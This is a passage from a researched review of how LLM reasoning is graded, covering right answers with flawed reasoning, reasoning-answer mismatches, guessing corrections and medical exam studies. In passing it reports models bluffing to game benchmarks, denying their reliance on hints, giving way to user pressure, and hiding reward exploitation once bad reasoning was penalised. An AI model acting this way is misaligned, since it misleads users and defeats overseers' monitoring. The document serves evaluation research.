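Only two solutions had a decisive error. One was for a question about a mathematical model of a violin with a mute, a device that adds mass to the bridge. Part of the task was to say whether the last of three listed quantities, a resonance frequency, would go up or down. The chatbot argued that a different quantity, an amplitude, would fall, and answered "down". The answer was right because the extra mass also lowers the frequency, but the chatbot's argument didn't establish that.

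The other question, from a theory with extra dimensions of space, was how many of a set of eigenvalues lie below 14. The model treated every nonzero eigenvalue as occurring exactly twice, then used a wrong frequency in its calculation. The eigenvalues it treated as a matching pair are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the model's total of three, including zero, was correct.

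Two out of 154 is 1.3%, but with so few cases, the underlying rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The rubric also leaves out some serious failures. If a model recalls the right formula without deriving it and makes no false statement, Yeadon and colleagues would pass the solution, although Ren and colleagues might call it a shortcut. The 1.3% therefore measures how often the argument depended on a false claim, which is narrower than how often a solution lacked an adequate argument.

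### Results for newer models

Models released since then score much higher, but the evidence on their reasoning is less detailed. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of modern particle physics. Twelve models scored above 95%. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all 75 correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 missed one.

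Liu and colleagues also checked whether each model's written derivation justified its answer. Even strong models sometimes gave right answers that their reasoning did not support, though this was less common in models with greater overall ability. Ren and colleagues found a similar decline across most successive model versions. For current models, however, unsupported answers are hard to interpret when a grader can see only a summary of the hidden working, because the model may have skipped a missing step or the summary may have left it out.

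In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, answered 98% correctly. The researchers graded only the final answers, so the score does not show how often correct answers rested on flawed reasoning.

They did make lucky guesses unlikely. Where the natural answer was a formula, they gave the agents values for the quantities involved, including some irrelevant ones, and asked for a number, which is hard to guess or to reach with a badly wrong method. But most of the 24 errors in the HLE physics solutions did not affect the result, so asking for a number would not catch them.

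### Why the figures disagree

Reported rates of faulty reasoning so far range from 1.3% to 100%, partly because the rubrics measure different things. The table below covers only right answers.

| Study | Does missing justification count? | Do harmless false claims count? | Share of right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes, if it affects validity | Yes | 3.5% to 51.8%, by benchmark |
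| *Right Is Not Enough* | Yes | Yes | 50.4% |
| Mang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 13.8% to 48.0%, by model, on selected problems |
| Ren and colleagues | Yes, at an essential step | No | 8.2% to 44.1%, by model |
| Yeadon and colleagues | No | Yes | 15.6%, or 1.3% for decisive errors |

In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, leaving out harmless errors reduces the number of flawed solutions from 24 to 2. The reduction might be smaller in olympiad mathematics, where the missing part of a solution is often the proof itself, but none of the other studies reports harmless errors separately.

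Changing how missing justifications are scored can also change the rate, even when the solutions stay the same. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions under written rules rather than mathematics or science, includes a check that requires a response to explain how its judgements on separate conditions lead to the decision. Removing this check reduced the average gap between correct answers and adequately justified ones from 40.2% to 35.7% across six models. Most of the gap remained, so this requirement was not the main cause.

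The results for physics are closer than the headline ranges suggest. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 5.2% of right answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on competition and HLE problems in physics. Yeadon and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and the same Claude and Gemini models, and their rates fall on either side of that figure, at 1.3% for decisive errors and 15.6% for errors of any kind. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because the 8.2% to 44.1% range includes mathematics, chemistry and weaker models, which the physics sample excludes.

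The two studies' results would still differ somewhat if they had used the same models and subject. Yeadon and colleagues told the models to put one logical operation in each numbered step and to show their algebra, which may have discouraged shortcuts. They also removed questions that needed only factual recall. Ren and colleagues used a neutral prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some of their problems had answers that were easy to search for or guess. Such answers may be why shortcuts appeared in 42% of solutions to HLE mathematics problems but only 16% of those to PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark that asks for formulas.

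Faulty answer keys can also distort the figures. If a key is wrong, a sound solution is marked wrong and left out of the calculation. A solution that reaches the key's wrong answer is kept, and its reasoning almost certainly contains a flaw. Both effects make flawed reasoning look more common among right answers. Yeadon and colleagues found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 HLE physics questions, and used corrected answers for the questions they kept. In Ren and colleagues' study, experts noticed defects in only about 3% of a sample that also included other subjects and benchmarks.

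*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a larger problem when physicists reviewed questions on which a model's answers had all been marked wrong. Excluding the defective questions left 116 of the 202 HLE physics questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the original set and 78.7% on the reduced one. The two scores are for different sets of questions, so the increase is partly due to the exclusions. Even so, a study that relies on the original keys may leave out many sound solutions.

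Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the rubric and graders stay the same. Results on the four benchmarks in Zheng and colleagues' study support the claim that flawed reasoning is more common on harder problems, as do the rates for the strongest model versions in Ren and colleagues' study. Comparing successive versions of one model on the same problems is also reasonable. Comparing different models by the share of their right answers that rest on flawed reasoning needs more care, because a stronger model gets more of the hard problems right, and flaws are more likely on those problems.

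The 51.8% on Omni-MATH and the 15.6% on HLE physics come from different models, subjects and questions, and from different treatments of missing justifications, so they do not show that models became three times as careful between 2024 and 2026. The 37.4% of HLE solutions with shortcuts is not comparable to the 51.8% either, because it is a share of all solutions rather than of right answers. A direct test of progress would be to run current models on the Omni-MATH problems and score their solutions with the 2024 rubric.

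## When the written reasoning and the final choice disagree

A model's written reasoning can be entirely true and still not support its final answer. Suppose a question asks which number is prime: (A) 21, (B) 23, (C) 25 or (D) 27. The model correctly finds factors of 21, 25 and 27, and then answers C. Its reasoning rules out every option except B, so the error is in how it went from the last step to the final choice.

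A grader can spot a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer without the answer key. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) counts an output as consistent if the reasoning leads to the answer, whether or not the answer is right. When a model wrongly argues that 21 is prime, its output is consistent if it answers A (prime) and inconsistent if it answers B (not prime), even though B is right.

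### A letter that does not match the reasoning

The plainest mismatch occurs when the reasoning favours one option but the model chooses another. In one of Santano's cases, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read a fragment of software build files and had to say which stage of its own development the text probably came from. In the summary of its reasoning, the model first leaned towards pretraining (option D) and ended up favouring evaluation (option A), but it answered D.

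*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) gives an example in which Alibaba's Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsil tissue is found. The user then asked, "Are you sure?" The model reached C again in its reasoning but replied, "D. at all three sites".

In both cases, a scorer can infer that the text does not support the choice. The cause is harder to establish. The model may have changed its answer after the last written step, or copied the wrong letter. Gemini's summary may have left out a final return to D. A copying error is unlikely in the tonsil example because the reply gives the wording of option D as well as its letter. A scorer can't make this check when the reply is only a letter.

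The scoring program can also create a mismatch. Some programs ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed list of answers at one point in its reply. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a multiple-choice question to a small model, Qwen3-4B, and asked it to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, with five numbers to choose from. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable first token was a letter that answered the quoted question. The program still returned a forecast because it compared only the five numbers.

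The score on an ordinary multiple-choice test can change if a program reads the model's probabilities for each letter instead of its written answer. Li and colleagues examined replies in which Qwen3-32B reasoned correctly but wrote the wrong answer. In 84% of them, the most probable letter immediately after the reasoning was the right one. A program that scored that letter would have marked most of these replies right, even though the written answers were wrong. A scorer should therefore read the full reply before blaming the model for a mismatch.

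### Contradictions, repeated runs and explanations written afterwards

Sometimes the reasoning contradicts itself. A model might write that 23 is prime, then write that 23 is divisible by 3 and 27 is prime, and answer B (23) without resolving the contradiction. The answer is right, but the reasoning supports D (27) as well as B, so it establishes neither, and a scorer still can't tell whether the model guessed.

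In a correction, unlike a contradiction, the model rejects its earlier claim and continues from the new one. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) counts self-corrected solutions separately. They made up 22% of one small model's right answers in a sample of 100, and another 18% contained errors the model never resolved. A grader who fails a solution for any false line would fail both groups.

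The boundary is hard to apply. Gemini's reasoning about the build files could count as a contradiction, since it favoured both D and A, or as a reconsideration that the final answer didn't reflect. Santano edited real transcripts to contain known kinds of inconsistency and used them to test Claude Opus 4.6 as an automated grader. Claude correctly labelled none of the five transcripts with contradictory reasoning, although it may have flagged some under another label.

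A model's explanation can also change between runs on the same question while its answer stays the same, because models usually choose words with some randomness. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 ten times and always answers 1/4. In six runs it correctly divides the numerator and denominator by 16, but in the other four it strikes out the sixes, which is not a valid method. Answer-only scoring gives 100% every time. A reasoning score based on one run gives either full credit or none, and only the average over many runs approaches 60%.

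Variation alone doesn't show that the explanations are irrelevant to the answer, because many questions have more than one sound argument. Both methods here produce 1/4. But a single sound explanation is weak evidence that the next one will be sound.

*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports a consistency score alongside accuracy to show how reliable the right answers are. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 80.3% for accuracy and 74.0% for consistency, while GPT-4o Mini scored 39.7% and 24.0%. Both scores measure the answers, so they don't show how often a model's explanation changed while its answer stayed the same.

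*When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (Kim, Kim and Goebel, 2026) gives a medical example that compares two versions of a model rather than two runs. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Both versions chose the same treatment for a cancer patient with nerve pain. The full version's reasoning cited the patient's symptoms and the failure of morphine to relieve them. The compressed version's reasoning added that morphine and lactulose, a laxative, may have contributed to the nerve pain.

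In the remaining case, the model chooses an answer first and explains it afterwards. This is easiest to see when the answer comes first in the reply. According to *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), models sometimes answer a true/false question correctly and then write faulty reasoning for it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have produced it, but if the model did hidden reasoning before replying, the explanation may be a fair account of that reasoning.

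The order of the written steps can also hide that the model chose its answer early. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimates at each step how strongly a model already favours the final answer, and records "premature convergence" when that preference settles at least two steps before the text states the answer. A scorer with only the transcript cannot make this estimate, because it requires access to the model's internal state or probabilities.

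An explanation can still be good if the model chose its answer before writing it. Mathematicians often guess a result before they prove it, and that doesn't make the proof worse. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) sorts these explanations by whether they contain false premises and whether the conclusion follows. A scorer can try to judge both from the text, without knowing when the model made its choice.

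### Measured rates of mismatch

Most of the measurements come from models that answer questions about images or video. Three research groups trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. Each then added a reward for consistency and used a language model to judge whether the reasoning matched the answer.

*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) rewarded right answers to which a slowly updated copy of the model assigned a high probability, given the reasoning. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shuffled the answer options, gave the model its original reasoning and rewarded it most for choosing the same right answer again. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier to score how well the reasoning matched the answer.

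| Study | Questions | Mismatch, trained without consistency reward | Mismatch, trained with consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Next action in a video | 42.1% | 17.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Video questions (MMVU) | 20.3% | 17.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 18.7% | 12.5% |
| Cao and colleagues | Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 9.9% | 6.5% |
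| Cao and colleagues | Visual perception (CVBench) | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Pattern puzzles (PuzzleVQA) | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Algorithmic puzzles (AlgoPuzzleVQA) | 12.5% | 2.5% |

The two MathVista rows show how much the set-up matters. They share a starting model and benchmark but differ in training data, judge and selection of questions, and one rate is almost twice the other. Definitions of a mismatch also differ. Chen and colleagues asked the judge whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer, a stricter test than checking that the two do not conflict. In one of their mismatches, the reasoning suggested moving a ball to a golf tee, but the answer was "hit ball with club".

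Cao and colleagues also counted an output as a mismatch if the reasoning contained no conclusion. By this measure, a smaller model with two billion parameters had a mismatch rate of 100% on the pattern puzzles, even though it answered 51.1% of them correctly. That rate probably reflects empty or unfinished reasoning more than arguments for the wrong option.

It is unclear whether rewarding right answers makes mismatches more common. Huang and colleagues found a mismatch rate of 17.7% on MMVU before reinforcement learning and 20.3% after it. People who checked 50 outputs from each version of the model found rates of 14% and 18%, a difference of only two outputs.

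The studies also disagree about whether the reasoning or the final answer is more likely to be right when the two don't match. Huang and colleagues tested another model, Video-R1-7B, on MMVU and found that 18.4% of outputs had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. Cao and colleagues found that the final answer was right more often than the one implied by the reasoning. On the pattern puzzles, 12.9% of all outputs had a right answer that did not match the reasoning, or about 17% of right answers. Training with the consistency reward cut this to 2.85% of outputs, or about 4% of right answers.

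A scorer therefore isn't always justified in replacing the stated answer with the one in the reasoning. Li and colleagues tried a similar repair on Qwen3-32B after users had repeatedly challenged its answers. When the reasoning and the reply disagreed, they had the model write a new answer to match the reasoning. On one set of general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13% of the replies it was applied to and changed 56% from right to wrong. They suggest that by then the reasoning contained both the right answer and the user's wrong one, and that the model could pick up either.

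Over eight challenges, the model abandoned a right answer on 12.0% of these questions, and in about half of those cases its reasoning still ended with the right option. With the reasoning mode switched off, it abandoned a right answer on 30.1% of questions, but the accompanying text still supported the right option in only 12.8% of those cases.

For larger models under ordinary conditions, Santano found rates from 0% to 26% in Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from safety tests, and multiple-choice questions usually had higher rates than open ones. Most of the flagged outputs had very thin reasoning or none, so the rates are a poor measure of how often these models argue for one option and choose another. Gemini's 26% is especially doubtful because Santano could see only summaries of its reasoning.

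Removing mismatches does not make the reasoning sound, since a model can give bad reasons for the option it selects. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* includes a human check of 100 problems that several small models had all answered correctly. Reviewers found unsound reasoning in 32% of solutions from a model trained with ordinary answer rewards and 27% from one trained with the method of Chen and colleagues.

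### What the text is evidence of

Each of these studies compares the text with the answer. Whether the text contributed to the answer is a separate question, which artificial school problems can test unusually cleanly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a program that generates word problems and records which quantities depend on which others. A second program can then check a written solution step by step.

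In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, and each salt marsh has 21 manatees, three more than the number of ilea in a manatee. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. The solver must add the organs in one manatee and multiply by the number of manatees. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts: 21 + 18 gives 16, and 21 × 16 gives 14. The checker confirms that each step uses quantities already defined, takes exactly the inputs the problem prescribes and does the arithmetic correctly, and that the solution ends with the requested quantity.

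Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on problems of up to 15 operations with valid solutions. They then tested the models on longer problems, using 4,096 problems at each length.

| Operations | Right answers | With an invalid solution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

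The 31.6% includes 352 solutions that the checker could not parse. Without them, the share is 19.7%. In another 377 solutions, a step used the wrong inputs. Most of these still reached the right answer because the wrong input led to the same value, or because the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Some are faults only by a strict standard. In the manatee problem, for example, a solution fails the check if it uses the number of manatees in place of the number of salivary glands, although the problem states that the two are equal.

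The researchers also trained models on solutions that belonged to unrelated problems. These models learned to write irrelevant text before every answer, and none of their solutions was valid, but they still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. A model trained to answer with no solution scored 87.6%, so the irrelevant text did not help. Most of the problems were short enough for the models to solve without writing anything down, so the 82% score is not strong evidence that the content of the text does not matter.

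Useful text made a large difference on longer problems. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on valid solutions scored 98.8%, the one trained without solutions 24.7%, and the one trained on unrelated solutions 19.9%. Always answering zero would score about 15%. A model trained on solutions with scrambled tokens in the first 30% of sentences scored 74.9%, even though none of its solutions passed the checker, so text can help a model compute an answer without being a valid argument for it.

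The results come from small models trained on synthetic data, and Puduppully and colleagues do not claim to have measured whether the text records the computation behind an answer. Researchers have studied that question in larger models by adding a hint to the prompt and, when the hint changes the answer, checking whether the explanation mentions it. According to Santano's summary, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that the reasoning revealed the use of hints less than 20% of the time. Santano also cites work by William Walden and Miriam Wanner (2026), who found that models denied relying on a hint even when asked to reflect on it.

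An explanation can be a valid argument even if it omits a cause of the model's choice. Suppose the prime-number question comes with a note that a professor favours B. The model chooses B because of the note, but its explanation correctly finds factors of the other three numbers. A grader judging the argument should pass it, but the explanation will mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose B.

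### Whether to grade the reasoning

These findings support an argument against grading reasoning at all. The written reasoning may not show how the chatbot reached its answer, so a flaw in the text may not be a flaw in the method, and a scorer who deducts marks for it may be penalising poor writing. This argument applies to scores meant to estimate ability, at least when the test is large and varied enough for the answers alone to measure it.

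The written reasoning can be informative even if it does not cause the final answer. In the iGSM tests with 23 operations, 94% of valid solutions came with a right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones, so the quality of the text was a strong clue to success on the same problem. The data do not show whether a right answer with an invalid solution predicts failure on the next problem, which a scorer would need to know before deducting marks from an estimate of ability.

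One reason to grade the explanation is that readers rely on it, so its premises and logic matter even if the model wrote it after making its choice. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) cites findings that people rated models' explanations above those of crowdworkers, and that explanations misled users when the model was wrong. Readers' reliance is therefore a good reason to grade explanations they will see, but a weaker reason to grade hidden working.

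The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the model's ability and the other is about the usefulness of its explanation. If a model's reasoning leads to 21 but its final choice is B, the correct answer, that choice can count towards an estimate of its accuracy, but the explanation deserves no credit from a teacher who planned to give it to a class.

Neither position settles what to reward in training. Rewarding only the answer would also reinforce the argument for 21, but if the text is graded, a model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which penalizing a model for bad reasoning made its text look harmless, but the model kept exploiting flaws in its reward.

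## Lucky guesses in multiple-choice tests

A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without any reasoning. A model that picks at random from four options will be right about a quarter of the time. A lucky guess is any correct answer reached without adequate grounds, and random choice is the only kind whose success rate can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

### The share of right answers owed to chance

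Suppose a test has 200 questions with four options each. A model knows the answers to 120 of them and guesses at random on the other 80. On average, 20 of those guesses will be right, for a total of 140 right answers, of which one in seven is a lucky guess. The number of lucky guesses varies from one run to the next, and will fall between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time.

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among n options on the rest, it guesses correctly on an average of (1 − k)/n of all questions. Its total share of right answers is then k + (1 − k)/n, and lucky guesses make up (1 − k)/(nk + 1 − k) of those right answers. This fraction is highest for weak models on tests with few options.

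| Share of answers known | Lucky share of right answers, two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 37% | 19% |
| 60% | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The classical correction for guessing starts with the number of right answers and subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by one less than the number of options. Suppose a test with four options per question yields 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Random guesses are wrong three times as often as they are right, on average, so 60 wrong answers suggest 20 lucky ones, and the corrected score is 140 − 60/3 = 120. The correction estimates how many answers were lucky but doesn't identify which ones.

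Some exams build this correction for guessing into their marks. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the Spanish MIR, the exam used to allocate specialist training posts to doctors. The exam's published net score is the number of right answers minus a third of the number of wrong ones.

If every model answers every question, the correction lowers the scores but doesn't change the ranking, because each extra right answer is worth the same amount. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried several scoring schemes from education on 31 language models and found a similar result. Its version of the penalty allowed models to abstain, but the ranking stayed close to the one from ordinary accuracy. Many models rarely abstained on the easier questions.

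### Where the correction fails

The correction assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or has no idea. Suppose the model can rule out two of the four options on each of the 80 questions it doesn't know. It guesses between the remaining two and gets 40 right, for a total of 160. The correction gives 160 − 40/3, or about 147, which is 27 more than the 120 answers it knows.

The correction can also subtract too much. If a common misconception leads the model to choose the same kind of wrong option on all 80 questions, it gets none of them right, but the correction still deducts marks for lucky guesses.

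| On the 80 questions it doesn't know, the model... | Right | Wrong | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among four options | 140 | 60 | 120 |
| Rules out two options and guesses between the others | 160 | 40 | 147 |
| Always chooses a tempting wrong option | 120 | 80 | 93 |

Real models seem to have a good deal of partial knowledge. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues sorted each model's MIR answers by the probability the model assigned to them. Even in the lowest-probability tenth, between 30% and 45% of answers were right, depending on the model, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. The net score therefore probably overstates how many answers came from full knowledge.

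Whether 147 is too generous is partly a matter of taste, since ruling out two options takes some knowledge. A scorer who wants to reward that knowledge can measure it directly with elimination scoring, one of the schemes in *Check The Scoreboard*. The model lists the options it thinks are wrong, and its score is the fraction of the wrong options that it lists, or zero if it lists the right one. A model that can rule out two of four options gets two-thirds of a point. Listing a third option at random would lower its expected score to half a point, so it does better to stop at two.

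Blind guessing still earns points under this rule. Two options struck out at random are both wrong half the time, which earns a third of a point on average. A variant removes this gain by giving a third of a point for each wrong option struck out and deducting a full point for striking out the right one.

### Penalties and confidence thresholds

Ordinary accuracy gives both a wrong answer and "I don't know" a score of zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a test-taker should therefore guess when unsure, because any guess might earn a point. A model that always guesses will score higher than one that knows just as much but admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise models for such tests are teaching them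 to bluff.

They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that is right with probability p then earns an average of p − (1 − p)L points by answering. If L is t/(1 − t), this average is positive only when p is greater than t, so the scorer can choose a confidence threshold t and calculate the penalty from it.

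| Answer only if more than this confident | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, a slip that Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, corrects to 3.)

The first row is the classical correction for four options. It removes the expected gain from a blind guess, but a model that has narrowed the options down to two can still expect to gain a third of a point by guessing. The MIR has this penalty, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used each model's record on seven of its examinations to decide which questions the model should leave blank on an eighth. For all four models and all eight examinations, the best policy was to answer every question. With a penalty of one point, leaving some questions blank would have been better, because every model was right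 less than half the time on the 10% of answers it was least sure of.

*Check The Scoreboard* also describes confidence-based marking, which replaces the choice between answering and abstaining with three levels of confidence. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The middle level has the highest expected score when the chance of being right is between two-thirds and four-fifths, and the top level does above that. A model that always claims high confidence will lose heavily if it is often wrong. The lowest level has no penalty, so a blind guess still earns something on average.

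These rules work only if the model follows them. According to Moon's summary of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), four leading models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had abstained every time.

Moon tested smaller open models, with three to eight billion parameters, mainly on short-answer questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The option to abstain affected the models' responses far more than the threshold did. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has considered how likely it is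 to be right, although larger models may do better.

### Asking for the reason as well

A penalty discourages test-takers from giving answers they doubt, but not answers they are confident in for a bad reason. In the earlier question about which of four numbers is prime, someone who believes that every number ending in 3 is prime will confidently choose the right answer, 23, though the same belief would lead them to call 33 prime. Their answer of 23 earns full marks under every rule above, including the top level of confidence-based marking, and the correction for guessing counts it as known.

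Science teachers have long had this problem. *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students' Misconceptions* (Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott, 2015) recounts that Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer discussed in 1992 how hard it was to prevent students from choosing the Newtonian answer by non-Newtonian reasoning in mechanics tests. Hestenes and his colleagues attributed the reverse case, a wrong answer from a student who reasoned correctly, to carelessness. Pinchas Tamir had students justify their choices in writing, and found that many who chose the right option could not give a correct justification.

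Written justifications take time to mark, so two-tier tests replace them with a second multiple-choice question. Treagust describes how to build one in *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching, learning*. The first tier is a content question, usually with two to four options. The second lists about four reasons, one correct and the others taken from interviews, students' written explanations and earlier research on misconceptions. A student gets credit only for choosing both the right option and the right reason.

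One item for 14- to 16-year-olds asks whether the compound of magnesium and oxygen can be used to line furnace walls. The answer is "true", and most students at that level find it easy. They must then say why:

- its lattice resembles that of silicon;
- the covalent bonds between magnesium and oxygen atoms are strong;
- the forces between magnesium oxide molecules are weak;
- there are strong ionic forces between the magnesium and oxide ions.

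The last reason is correct. A student who guesses at random in both tiers has a one-in-eight chance of credit, compared with one in two for the first tier alone. A student who knows that the statement is true but not why still has a one-in-four chance.

The wrong reasons also show a teacher what to correct. Treagust reports that a 19-item test of chemical analysis, given to 915 students, revealed 18 misconceptions, each held by at least 10% of them. For example, 29% thought that a precipitate disappears when more reagent is added because the extra liquid gives it more room to dissolve.

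### Weaknesses of two-tier tests

A printed list of reasons can give the answer away. Students may recognise a reason they could not have produced themselves, or choose one because it best fits their first answer or is partly true. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues describe a study by Griffard and Wandersee in which six college students thought aloud while taking a two-tier test on photosynthesis. The study left it unclear whether wrong answers came from misconceptions or from the test's wording. Some later tests added a blank line for students whose reason was not on the list.

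Two-tier tests also can't separate knowledge from a lucky pair of guesses, or a misconception from simple ignorance. Researchers have tried to fix this by asking students how sure they are of their answers.

| Test | What the student gives | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-tier | An option and a reason | Both right |
| Three-tier | The same, plus one confidence rating | Both right, and the student is sure |
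| Four-tier | The same, with a separate rating for each | Both right, and the student is sure of each |

The fourth tier matters when a student is sure of the answer but unsure of the reason. A three-tier test takes one confidence rating for both, so that student may say "sure" and get full credit. A four-tier test takes a separate rating for each, so the scorer records a lack of knowledge. However, the test is longer, and students' first answer can still influence which reason they choose. Of the 273 studies of science misconceptions in the review, only 9% used two tiers, 3% used three and 1% used four.

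The format is convenient for testing language models because a program can mark both tiers against a key. But the model would only have to recognise a reason, which is easier than writing one. A good score would be weak evidence of the quality of the explanations it gives to users, so someone still has to read those.

### Flawed reasons in medical examinations

Some of the most direct evidence on multiple-choice answers comes from medicine, because physicians can compare a model's reasoning with published explanations. Three studies counted the correct answers that came with flawed reasoning.

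| Study | Model | Right answers examined | With flawed reasons | Who judged the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4V | 169 | 35.5% | One physician per question |
| Choi (2023) | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 178 | 3.4% | The author |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues (2026) | Four open models | 60 to 79 per model | 13% to 38% | A language model |

The models in the first two rows are several generations old, so those rates are out of date. The rates still show how much results depend on the questions and the rubric.

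*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right option 81.6% of the time, slightly more often than physicians working without reference books (77.8%). The researchers told it to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, in three separate sections. Physicians who had the official answer and explanation checked each section for errors.

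Most of the flaws were in the image descriptions. Of the correct answers, 27.2% had a flawed image description, 12.4% had flawed reasoning and 8.9% had flawed medical knowledge. Some had flaws in more than one section. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but missed that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right option without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar eye condition.

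Blind guessing can't account for most of the 60 right answers for which the physicians found flawed reasoning. GPT-4V got 38 of the five-option questions wrong, so the classical correction for guessing suggests about 10 lucky guesses.

The 35.5% is still a rough figure. Physicians could label a section "partially correct" for a minor omission, so some of the flaws may have been small. When more physicians judged the 34 internal medicine cases again, agreement was only moderate for image descriptions. The rate could also be too low, since across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly tended to find more flaws.

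Choi (2023), in *Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool*, found a much lower rate on pharmacology questions from a Korean medical examination. When ChatGPT had to explain its choice, 6 of its 178 right answers came with an incorrect explanation. Of its 56 wrong answers, 46 also came with an incorrect explanation, while the other 10 had a correct explanation followed by the wrong choice.

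Part of the gap between 3.4% and 35.5% comes from images, because Choi removed every question with a figure. More than half of the remaining questions asked for simple recall, where a right answer is less likely to come with a bad argument. Choi was also the only person who rated the explanations. The 234 responses came from only 78 questions, each asked with three different prompts, so the six cases don't give a precise rate.

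Other medical studies can't show how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning because of how they selected explanations to review. Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, examined explanations only for questions the models had answered wrongly. Reviewers found several in which the medical facts were accurate but the conclusion was wrong, which is the opposite of a lucky guess.

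### Wrong reasons for rejecting an option

The newer MIR study has a narrower focus, testing whether a model that picks the right option also rejects the others for good reasons. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used 108 questions for which physicians had published comments on at least two options. For each option, models had to say whether it was the one to mark and give a one-sentence reason. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared these reasons with the physician's. It accepted a different reason if clinically correct and sufficient, and failed reasons that were false, irrelevant, unsupported or too vague.

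| Model | Right answers | With at least one option rejected for a wrong reason | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% | 27% to 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% | 12% to 29% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% | 9% to 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% | 7% to 24% |

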